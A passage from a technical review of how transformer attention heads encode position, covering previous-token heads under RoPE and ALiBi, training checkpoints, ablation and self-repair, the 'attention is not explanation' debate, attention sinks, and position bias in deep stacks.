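| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 0.79 |

The two groups don't overlap, and the result is the same for the top one, three or ten heads. Li's explanation is that a model with absolute positions can match the position vectors of neighbouring tokens with a symmetric *M*, because the causal mask hides the token at offset +1. RoPE models build the preference from rotations, which leave a trace in *M*.

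ALiBi is a useful test of this explanation because it adds position to the score directly, so *M* needs no positional structure. The heads of BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, do resemble those of the absolute-position models. However, ALiBi's penalty is smallest at offset 0, so a previous-token head still has to turn attention away from the current token. A symmetric *M* can do this by giving a token a low score with itself.

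Seven models is a small sample. The probability of such a clean separation by chance is 1 in 35 (0.029), the lowest possible with three models on one side and four on the other. The two Pythia models come from one family, and counting them as a single case raises the probability to 1 in 15. Only one model uses ALiBi, only one applies RoPE to all dimensions, and none has a learned bias table. By Li's reasoning, the peaked heads of a T5-style model should look like BLOOM's, but nobody seems to have checked.

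Across all heads in the RoPE models, *D* helps to predict the previous-token score. In the two Pythia models, this association shrinks by 61% and 38% when Li controls for how each head uses the rotating pairs. Controls built from randomly re-paired dimensions also shrink it, by 31% to 38% on average, so much of the link between *D* and RoPE depends on which dimensions RoPE rotates, not on their exact pairing and rates.

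A signature is also a poor predictor of a head's importance. In GPT-2 small, Li removed the antisymmetric part of *M* from each head in turn. The loss on an induction task rose from 0.21 to 1.77 for head 5.1, an induction head, and by about 50% for head 4.11, a known previous-token head. Removing it from most other heads had little effect, and none of the weight-based measures predicted which removals would matter. Li had also predicted that induction heads would be strongly directional, but their QK products turned out to be closer to symmetric. This makes sense if they match the current token with a copy that an earlier head has written. The weights support this explanation, since 4.11 writes more strongly than any other earlier head into the directions that the QK circuits of 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 read.

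### When the signature appears

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many points in training. Li examined 22 such checkpoints of Pythia-410m and another 22 of Pythia-160m.

Over the first half-billion tokens, every head looked random. Previous-token attention then formed abruptly. In both models, the head that became the main previous-token head scored 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Between those checkpoints, the directional share of its RoPE weights went from the bottom 4% of heads to the top 10%. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the behaviour or the signature came first. Induction followed, also between about 1 and 4 billion tokens.

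The other heads changed later, as training continued to 300 billion tokens. The median *D* across all heads fell from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while previous-token heads stayed close to the random value. Previous-token heads therefore have a high percentile in finished models because they kept a property that most other heads lost, not because training made them unusually rotational.

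The history also limits what one can predict from the weights. In a test planned in advance, Li found that a future previous-token head does not stand out before it starts to attend to offset −1.

### Training models under constraints

Ablating part of a trained model shows whether the model depends on that part, but not whether it could have learned to do without it. To test that, Li trained two-layer models without MLPs, using penalties that ruled out one kind of solution.

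In the training data, each sequence has its own random rule for which token follows which. The next token obeys the rule 90% of the time and is random otherwise. Memorizing pairs doesn't help, because the rule changes with every sequence, so the model has to look for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Li trained five models under each condition:

| Positions | Constraint | Steps until induction forms | Relative to no constraint |
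|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | 600 | |
| Absolute | Symmetric *M* | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | None | 940 | |
| RoPE | Symmetric *M* | About 1,560 | 1.66 times |
| RoPE | No directional term | About 1,320 | 1.4 times |

Every constrained model eventually learned the task as well as the unconstrained ones and formed strong previous-token and induction heads, but the delays are clear even with so few runs. Every model with a symmetric *M* took longer than every unconstrained model with the same kind of position encoding. The learning times of RoPE models without the directional term overlapped only slightly with those of the unconstrained ones.

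The last row is the most relevant to the ablation of head 5.2. Removing the directional term from a trained head did great damage, yet models that never had the term still learned to attend to offset −1. They used the cosine term alone, which treats offsets −1 and +1 alike, and the causal mask hides +1. Such a head needs at least two pairs to prefer offset −1 to offsets 0 and −2. Suppose one pair turns by 0.56 radians per token with strength 1, and another turns by 1 radian per token with strength −0.38, where a negative strength means that the query and key point in opposite directions. The total is 0.62 at distance 0, 0.64 at distance 1 and 0.59 at distance 2. The peak is in the right place but very shallow, so the head would need long query and key vectors to sharpen it. Li doesn't report whether the trained models found this solution.

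In a RoPE model, by contrast, making *M* symmetric produced a head whose preference over distances was indistinguishable from that of an unconstrained head. *M* describes only the cosine terms, so the constraint left the directional term free.

The result for absolute positions is harder to fit with the rest. Previous-token heads look close to symmetric in the large models, but in the toy models the fastest solution was antisymmetric, and forcing symmetry caused the longest delay. Li suggests that large models reach the symmetric solution because they train on about a thousand times more data. That is possible, but the toy models didn't move towards it during training, and nobody has run the experiment at scale.

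Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found a similar difference between the effects of ablating heads and constraining them in training. They studied why language models' predictions match human reading times best early in training and then less well. They suspected that the cause was the induction heads and syntax-following heads that form around that time. Ablating single heads gave mixed results. Removing the strongest induction heads tended to improve the match in Pythia-70M but often worsened it in small GPT-2 models. When they suppressed the formation of specialized heads during training, the match declined less. They conclude that these heads change what the model learns afterwards, an effect that removing a head from the finished model can't undo. Their study doesn't cover previous-token heads, but the same could be true of them.

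### One RoPE head for a whole task

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, found an extreme case of dependence on one head. They trained six-layer models to give the distance between two special trigger words in a random sequence, then zero-ablated each head in turn.

In the RoPE model, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made almost no difference. Gu and colleagues call this a "deposit pattern". The pattern didn't appear when the task was to count trigger words, where position is irrelevant. When they trained models in which only some heads used RoPE, one or two such heads were enough for nearly full accuracy.

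They argue that RoPE itself causes the concentration. In their mathematical analysis, a head with a small early advantage gets a larger learning signal, and the advantage grows as the signal passes back through the layers. The analysis makes several idealized assumptions, but an experiment supports its general direction. They tried DeepSeek-V3's partly rotated attention:

| Attention | Accuracy on distance | Accuracy on counting |
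|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64% | 69.43% |
| Partly rotated | 88.34% | 97.41% |
| No positional encoding | 3.51% | 77.69% |

With partial rotation, no single head was indispensable. Adding absolute position vectors to the RoPE model had a weaker effect. It spread the work across heads in the first layer, but the work was concentrated again in later layers.

Gu and colleagues note that the pattern is also absent from the model without positional encoding, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. That model gets only 3.51% of the distances right, so removing a head can barely lower its accuracy.

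The result also concerns a different kind of head from the one Li studied. The trigger words can be many different distances apart, so the crucial head has to distinguish distances rather than prefer one. A plot of its average attention might have no peak. The T5-style bias failed on this task, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its inability to tie distance to particular tokens. But T5-style biases can select a fixed distance, as an earlier section described, so this failure is weak evidence about peaked heads in T5.

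### Pruning and fixed patterns in translation

Older work on translation models gives the clearest evidence that some heads do little more than attend to a fixed offset. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head a gate and penalized open gates, so that training would remove the heads the model didn't need. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. Specialized heads were removed last, including positional heads, which Voita and colleagues define as heads whose largest weight falls on one particular offset at least 90% of the time, in practice −1 or +1.

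In their review, Kadem and Zheng write that Voita and colleagues found positional heads to be among the least important. This is hard to reconcile with Voita and colleagues' own conclusion about specialized heads, and the original paper is the better authority.

If a head always attends to the same offset, a fixed pattern should be able to replace its learned attention. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tested this by replacing all but one head in each encoder layer with fixed patterns based on position. Translation quality stayed about the same, and with little training data it improved by up to 3 BLEU. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced all self-attention in both the encoder and decoder with fixed bell curves centred near the current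 token. BLEU barely changed, but it fell significantly when they also fixed the attention from the translation to the source sentence, where the relevant word can be almost anywhere.

These experiments show that fixed distance preferences are sufficient for much of the self-attention in a translation model. They don't show that ordinary models rely on such preferences, because the researchers trained the modified models with the fixed patterns from the start, so the value vectors and MLPs could adapt to them, as Li's toy models adapted to their constraints. Sentence-level translation also requires little long-range attention, and the same replacement may not work in language models that use long contexts.

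### Redundancy and self-repair

Most heads in a trained model seem unimportant when removed one at a time. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues that tested each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed very little. One reason is that several heads can do the same job.

Suppose two previous-token heads both supply an induction head with a copy of the preceding token. Each copy raises the correct token's score by 8, and 500 tokens are visible:

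| Previous-token heads left | Score advantage | Induction head's attention to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | Almost 100% |
| One | 8 | 86% |
| None | 0 | 0.2% |

Removing either head alone lowers performance by 14 percentage points, while removing both destroys the circuit. The two separate effects add up to only 28 points, far less than the effect of removing both heads. If several of Li's strong previous-token heads feed the same induction heads, ablating them in groups should reveal it.

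Layer normalization can also hide a head's contribution, as Olsson and colleagues point out. For example, two heads might each write 3 in the direction of the correct answer, while the rest of the residual stream has length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then √52, or about 7.2, so the answer's component is 0.83 after rescaling to length 1. Without one of the heads, the total length is 5 and the rescaled component is 0.6. Ablating that head removes half of the signal but reduces the normalized signal by only 28%.

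Later components can also change what they do in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that normally contribute little to naming the right person in a sentence, but take over when the researchers remove the heads that usually do it. Self-repair differs from redundancy, which exists before the ablation. To separate the two, one can hold later components at their values from a normal run. If the effect of the ablation grows, those components had been compensating for it.

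A null result therefore doesn't show that a head does nothing. Head 4.11, for example, was nearly redundant for predicting acronyms, but it may matter more in a task where the model can't get the same information elsewhere.

A large effect is ambiguous for other reasons. If removing the Claude Haiku 3.5 head that responds to years, long words and line breaks made the model worse at predicting where lines end, that effect would be unrelated to the head's peak at offset −1. The ablation may also disturb components that never used the head's information. Olsson and colleagues give the example of an MLP neuron that stops working because losing the head's output shifts the neuron's input, as if its bias had changed.

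To control for such disturbance, Gu and colleagues removed the position vectors from the activations at each layer of a model with absolute positions and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. Removing the position vectors did more damage at every layer, so the model was using the information in them. When they repeated the test on a model with both absolute positions and RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer, even though removing either kind of vector could still lower accuracy.

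## From a head's attention to the model's use of context

A head that gives most of its attention to nearby tokens doesn't necessarily get most of its output from them, and a model built from such heads doesn't necessarily rely mainly on nearby text. Inferring either from a plot of attention by distance can be wrong, even when the model's distance preferences are known exactly.

Researchers debated whether high attention means high influence most intensely in 2019, and they tested it mainly on text classifiers rather than language models.

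### Do attention weights explain predictions?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a state vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how quickly the prediction changes with a word's input, and with the effect of deleting the word. Across datasets, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings.

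They also expected the prediction to change if attention moved to other words. To test this, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and separately searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. The model scored one negative review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), with much of its attention on "waste". When attention shifted to "was", the score stayed the same, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. Such cases were common, but changing the weights did change the prediction when the model detected diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words can be enough to identify it.

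Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter to the model's prediction, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. One of their main model designs attends to sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, the decision stayed the same both when they removed the sentence with the highest weight and when they instead removed a random one. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any of which is enough.

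They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, removing items in order of gradient took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention in some documents, and more in others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large. Attention order usually did better than random order, so the weights did contain some information about importance.

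Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to how Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights. A trained model computes these weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Finding another possible explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

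Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. When they fixed all attention weights at the same value, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Shuffling the weights on these tasks can't reveal much, since the model hardly uses them. On four other tasks, they successfully trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words, although the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

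They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word separately, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
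| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful than the alternatives, and on both sets of reviews the alternatives were worse than equal weights. The original weights therefore reflect something about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that different weights can produce the same predictions, so the weights can't be the only faithful account of a decision.

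### What carries over to transformer heads

Serrano and Smith didn't test self-attention or layers with several heads, and note that these could behave differently. Their most transferable result is that when their models didn't mix information between words before attention, ranking words by attention was about as good as ranking them by gradient, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same contrast. In a model that processes each word separately, attention's average correlations with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Much of the problem in recurrent models therefore comes from state vectors that contain information about other words.

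Transformers have this problem too, from the second layer on. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions the "token continuity assumption", the idea that a vector deep in the network still represents the token at its position. A previous-token head in the first layer reads the previous token, but one in the tenth layer reads a vector at offset −1 that may contain information from much earlier in the text.

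The finding that very different attention weights give the same prediction applies less well to language models. The classifiers it was based on reduce a whole text to a single number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that this leaves many ways to reach the same answer. The film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, so for an average review there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. In a language model, the adjusted weights would have to preserve the probabilities of tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

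Even so, a transformer head's output doesn't determine its attention weights. If its value vectors have 64 coordinates, a change in the weights leaves the output unchanged if it satisfies 65 equations, one for each coordinate and one to keep the sum at 1. With 179 tokens, that leaves at least 114 independent ways to change the weights. In practice, the weights of a peaked head can change much less, because they can't be negative. If the previous token has 98% of the attention, most of it can move to other tokens only if some mixture of their value vectors closely matches the previous token's, for instance because the same word occurs again.

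*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier debate relied largely on classifiers, and tests language models more directly, using GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2. It first verifies that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The first step matters because an intervention that barely moves attention would leave the output unchanged whether or not the model relies on that attention.

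### A large weight on a short vector

An attention weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution to a head's output. The head multiplies the weight by a vector that its OV circuit computes from the token. Write *f*(*x*) for that vector, and the output at position *i* is

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the contribution of token *j* by the length of its whole term, which is its weight times the length of *f*(*x*). Here is an example with invented numbers:

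| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length of *f*(*x*) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Length of the contribution | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Token A gets nine times as much attention as token B, but B contributes more than five times as much to the head's output. If A is the previous token and B is far away, the head looks local in an attention plot even though most of its output comes from B.

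Reversals this large are probably rare. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vectors in every head of BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. On average, the standard deviation of their length was 22% of the mean. A vector one standard deviation above the mean is thus about 1.6 times as long as a vector one standard deviation below it, which is too small a difference to overturn a ninefold difference in attention. In the head with the most variable lengths, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of 13, so a reversal like the one in the table is possible there, but only near the extremes.

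The lengths depend strongly on the type of token. Averaged over all of BERT's heads, rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length), while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). If the same holds within a previous-token head, the head copies less from "the" than from "Zambia" even when it gives both the same attention. This difference matters more for individual examples than for a distance profile averaged over many texts, because common and rare words occur at nearly every offset. Tokens with a fixed place in the text are an exception.

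Vector length isn't a complete measure of influence either. If one token contributes a vector of length 3, another contributes its opposite, and a third contributes a vector of length 1 at right angles to both, the first two cancel and the output is the third token's contribution, even though it is the shortest. *Contribution Weights* (2026) measures a token's importance using the direction of its vector as well as its length and attention weight. It removed tokens from grade-school mathematics problems in order of importance and measured the change in perplexity. Its measure predicted importance better than raw attention and two measures based on attention and value vectors, for every model, dataset and removal rate it tested.

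Raw attention can still be useful when combined across layers. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score input tokens by how consistently they receive the highest attention from layer to layer. They report that this is about as faithful as more complex methods and takes 30% less time. But the method ranks a prompt's tokens by importance, so the result doesn't support reading one head's attention as a measure of that head's influence.

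### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the clearest case of large weights with little influence. A head's weights must add up to 1, even when no visible token contains anything useful to it. If one token's vector *f*(*x*) is very short, the head can give that token most of its attention and output almost nothing.

In BERT, the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, seems to have this role. Clark and colleagues (2019) found that it receives very large weights but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suggested that heads attend to it when their usual function does not apply. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the separator's contribution and found that it is small despite the large weights. Its vector also tends to be shorter where its weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). They measured this only in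 BERT, so applying this explanation to GPT-2's sink at the first token is an extrapolation.

If the sink contributes nothing, a head's output is the average over the remaining tokens multiplied by the share of attention they receive. If two heads have the same average but one has 57% of its attention on the sink and the other has 97%, the first head's output is about 14 times as large.

However, a sink can still be useful for some purposes. In the acronym circuit described earlier, GPT-2 seems to use the amount of attention on the first token as a clue to position.

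### Local heads in a deep model

Even if every head gets its information from nearby tokens, the model can still use distant text, because each layer after the first receives inputs that already contain information from further back. If every head attends to tokens at most *w* positions back, information can travel up to *Lw* positions in *L* layers. In a 12-layer model, that is 60 positions when *w* is 5 and 1,536 when *w* is 128.

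The maximum reach is a poor guide to where the information comes from. For example, a stack might have 12 layers with one head each, with every head spreading its attention evenly over the current token and the five before it. In the simplest case, each layer replaces a token's vector with the head's output. Information then comes from 30 tokens back on average, even though no head attends more than five tokens back, and about 95% of it comes from between 18 and 42 tokens back. The current token and the token 60 positions back each contribute only about one part in 2 billion, because there is only one path through the layers from each.

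Real transformers add each layer's output to the residual stream instead of replacing the vector. If the old vector and the head's output each make up half of the new one, the average distance falls to 15 tokens, which is still three times any head's maximum attention distance. This fits Shaw and colleagues' suggestion that stacked layers explain why their translation models did nearly as well with very short clipping distances as with long ones.

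### How depth favours early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, develop a mathematical theory of such stacks. Their basic model has one head per layer and leaves out MLPs and the residual stream. Write $A^{(0)}$ for the first layer's table of attention weights and $A^{(t)}$ for the table of layer *t* + 1. The share of input token *j* in the final vector at position *i* is then an entry in the product of these tables:

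$$P^{(t)}_{ij} = \big(A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(1)} A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}$$

This adds up all the paths information can take from *j* to *i*, one step per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any text, with a causal mask and bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

The mask causes this because the first token can attend only to itself. Later tokens take in information from the first one at every layer, but it never takes in anything from them. Even attention over "the cat sat" is enough to produce the effect. The vector at "sat" draws on the three input tokens as follows:

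| Layers | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

A sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, slows this process but does not stop it. If all tokens can attend to the same opening passage, the tokens in that passage share the dominant role.

The theorem describes a limit that real models may be far from. The proof gives an upper bound on the share of each token after the first. For the token at position *j*, each layer multiplies this bound by at least 1 − (*j* − 1)ε. In a text of *N* tokens, ε must be below 1/*N*, so with 1,000 tokens, the bound on the second token's share falls by less than 10% over 100 layers. The residual stream also slows the growth of the first token's share. If half of each vector stays in place at every layer, the first token's share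 after four layers in the example is 56% instead of 89%.

The heads can matter a lot at realistic depths. After 12 layers of perfect previous-token heads, the vector at position 500 contains only information from position 488. The theorem excludes perfect heads because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but sharp heads can come close enough that the first token gains almost no influence in any practical number of layers.

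Wu and colleagues connect their result to attention sinks. They cite experiments by Xiangming Gu and colleagues in which models with a sliding window had a sink at the first token of the text, not at the first token of each window. Models with a shared opening passage had sinks throughout that passage. The same tokens dominate in the theorems. The match is suggestive, but a sink is a large weight in a single layer, while the theorems concern shares accumulated over many layers.

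A large accumulated share need not mean a large influence either. The formula multiplies attention weights, but a token's contribution also depends on the vector that reaches the end of the path, after a value matrix has transformed it at every layer. If the first token's vector is very short, as expected of a sink, its share could be 89% while other tokens provide most of the output.

### Distance decay in a stack

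Distance penalties work against the pull towards early tokens. Wu and colleagues analyse a penalty of *m* per token, the form that ALiBi uses, and obtain the following share for a token at distance *x* after *t* + 1 layers, up to constant factors:

$$P^{(t)} \propto \binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

Information can travel *x* tokens in one layer or split the distance among several, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to split it. Every path has the same total penalty, *mx*, because each token adds *m*. A greater distance therefore increases the penalty but also the number of paths.

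With one layer there is only one path for each distance, so the share falls steadily. With two layers there are *x* + 1 paths. If *m* is 1/2, the share at distances 1, 2 and 3 is 1.21, 1.10 and 0.89 times the share at distance 0, so the peak is at the previous token. Wu and colleagues find that the peak in general is near

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

Using the steepest and shallowest slopes of an eight-head ALiBi model, the formula gives these distances:

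| Layers | Peak with slope 1/2 | Peak with slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 255 |
| 12 | 17 | 2,810 |
| 24 | 35 | 5,880 |

A single head with slope 1/2 gives the most weight to the current token, but twelve such heads in succession give the most weight to tokens about 17 positions back. If the predicted peak falls before the start of the text, the earliest tokens get the most weight.

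These numbers are rough guides for a real model. ALiBi models have heads with different slopes in every layer, and the residual stream lets information stay at the same position from layer to layer, which moves the peak closer. The unspecified constant factors also allow content scores to shift the peak. The more robust result is that a decline with distance in every layer doesn't imply a decline in the model as a whole.

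Wu and colleagues derive a similar formula for RoPE, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance:

$$P^{(t)} \propto \binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-c\,x^2\theta^2}$$

The peak again moves further back with more layers and closer with faster rotation. This version assumes that each head uses only its slowest pair, which leaves out the fast pairs that previous-token heads use. It also assumes that the total angle between query and key stays within half a turn. Because θ is about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the decay is much weaker than ALiBi's.

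### Tests on small networks

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained attention-only networks, again with one head per layer, followed by a small classifier. Each input is a list of eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. The network must give the label of the listed item that belongs to the same class as the query. During training, that item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the data did not favor any position.

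For testing, they used new classes and put identical items in two places on the list. They compared accuracy when the correct answer was in the earlier place with accuracy when it was in the later one. Across five training runs, deeper networks favoured earlier places more strongly, with every type of position encoding tested. ALiBi-style penalties and RoPE both shifted the preference towards recent items, the penalties more strongly. These results agree with the theory, and because the two items are identical, differences in content can't explain them. The sequences have only 17 tokens, though, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the effect in long documents.

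Training data also had a large influence. In a second experiment with two-layer networks, the answer was always in the first or last position during training. Networks with sinusoidal position vectors or RoPE learned to favour both ends and were less accurate in the middle. Large language models often have the same weakness, known as "lost in the middle". The two-layer networks didn't show it when the training data favoured no position.

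A network with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against a proposal by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the mask allows a model to imitate a position encoding. The evidence seems too limited to support that conclusion. The earlier construction of a previous-token head with a flat bias uses each token's position and the square of that position. A two-layer network without MLPs between its layers may be unable to compute these, but a larger network might be able to.

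### RoPE need not favour either end

In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) examine how position affects transformer-based recommendation systems that predict a customer's next choice from past ones. They analyse a single head that attends to the customer's history, first with an additive bias and then with RoPE.

For the additive bias, they multiply every entry by a strength α and calculate how the share of attention on recent history changes. If *S* is that share, and $\bar b_{\text{near}}$ and $\bar b_{\text{far}}$ are the average biases of recent and older tokens, weighted by attention, then

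$$\frac{dS}{d\alpha} = S\,(1-S)\,\big(\bar b_{\text{near}} - \bar b_{\text{far}}\big)$$

If recent tokens receive 30% of the attention and their average bias is 2 higher than that of older tokens, increasing α by 0.1 raises their share by about 4 percentage points. Han and colleagues assume that every recent token has a bias at least as high as every older one, so a stronger bias can only increase attention to recent tokens. A learned table need not satisfy this assumption. Head 27 in Flan-T5-XL suppresses nearby tokens, so a stronger bias would reduce its attention to them.

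With RoPE, no such rule holds. Han and colleagues compare two tokens with identical keys at different distances. The contribution of each pair of dimensions depends on the angle between query and key before rotation as well as on the distance, so either token can score higher. For example, suppose one pair has strength 1 and turns by 0.001 radians per token, and the two tokens are 100 and 900 positions back. If the query and key start out aligned, the nearer token scores 0.995 and the farther one 0.622. If the key starts one radian ahead of the query, the scores are reversed. The head can therefore favour either recent or early history, depending on what it has learned.

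This limits how far the RoPE formula of Wu and colleagues applies. Their formula describes stacks in which every head decays with distance, and heads with other angles can behave differently. Han and colleagues analyse only one head, so they don't establish what a stack of such heads would favour.

They identify a case in which RoPE must favour recent tokens. If every active pair starts aligned and rotates by at most a quarter turn over the whole history, faster rotation always moves attention towards recent tokens. For a pair that rotates by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the condition holds for histories of up to about 15,700 tokens. For the fastest pair, which rotates by 1 radian per token, it fails at a distance of two tokens.
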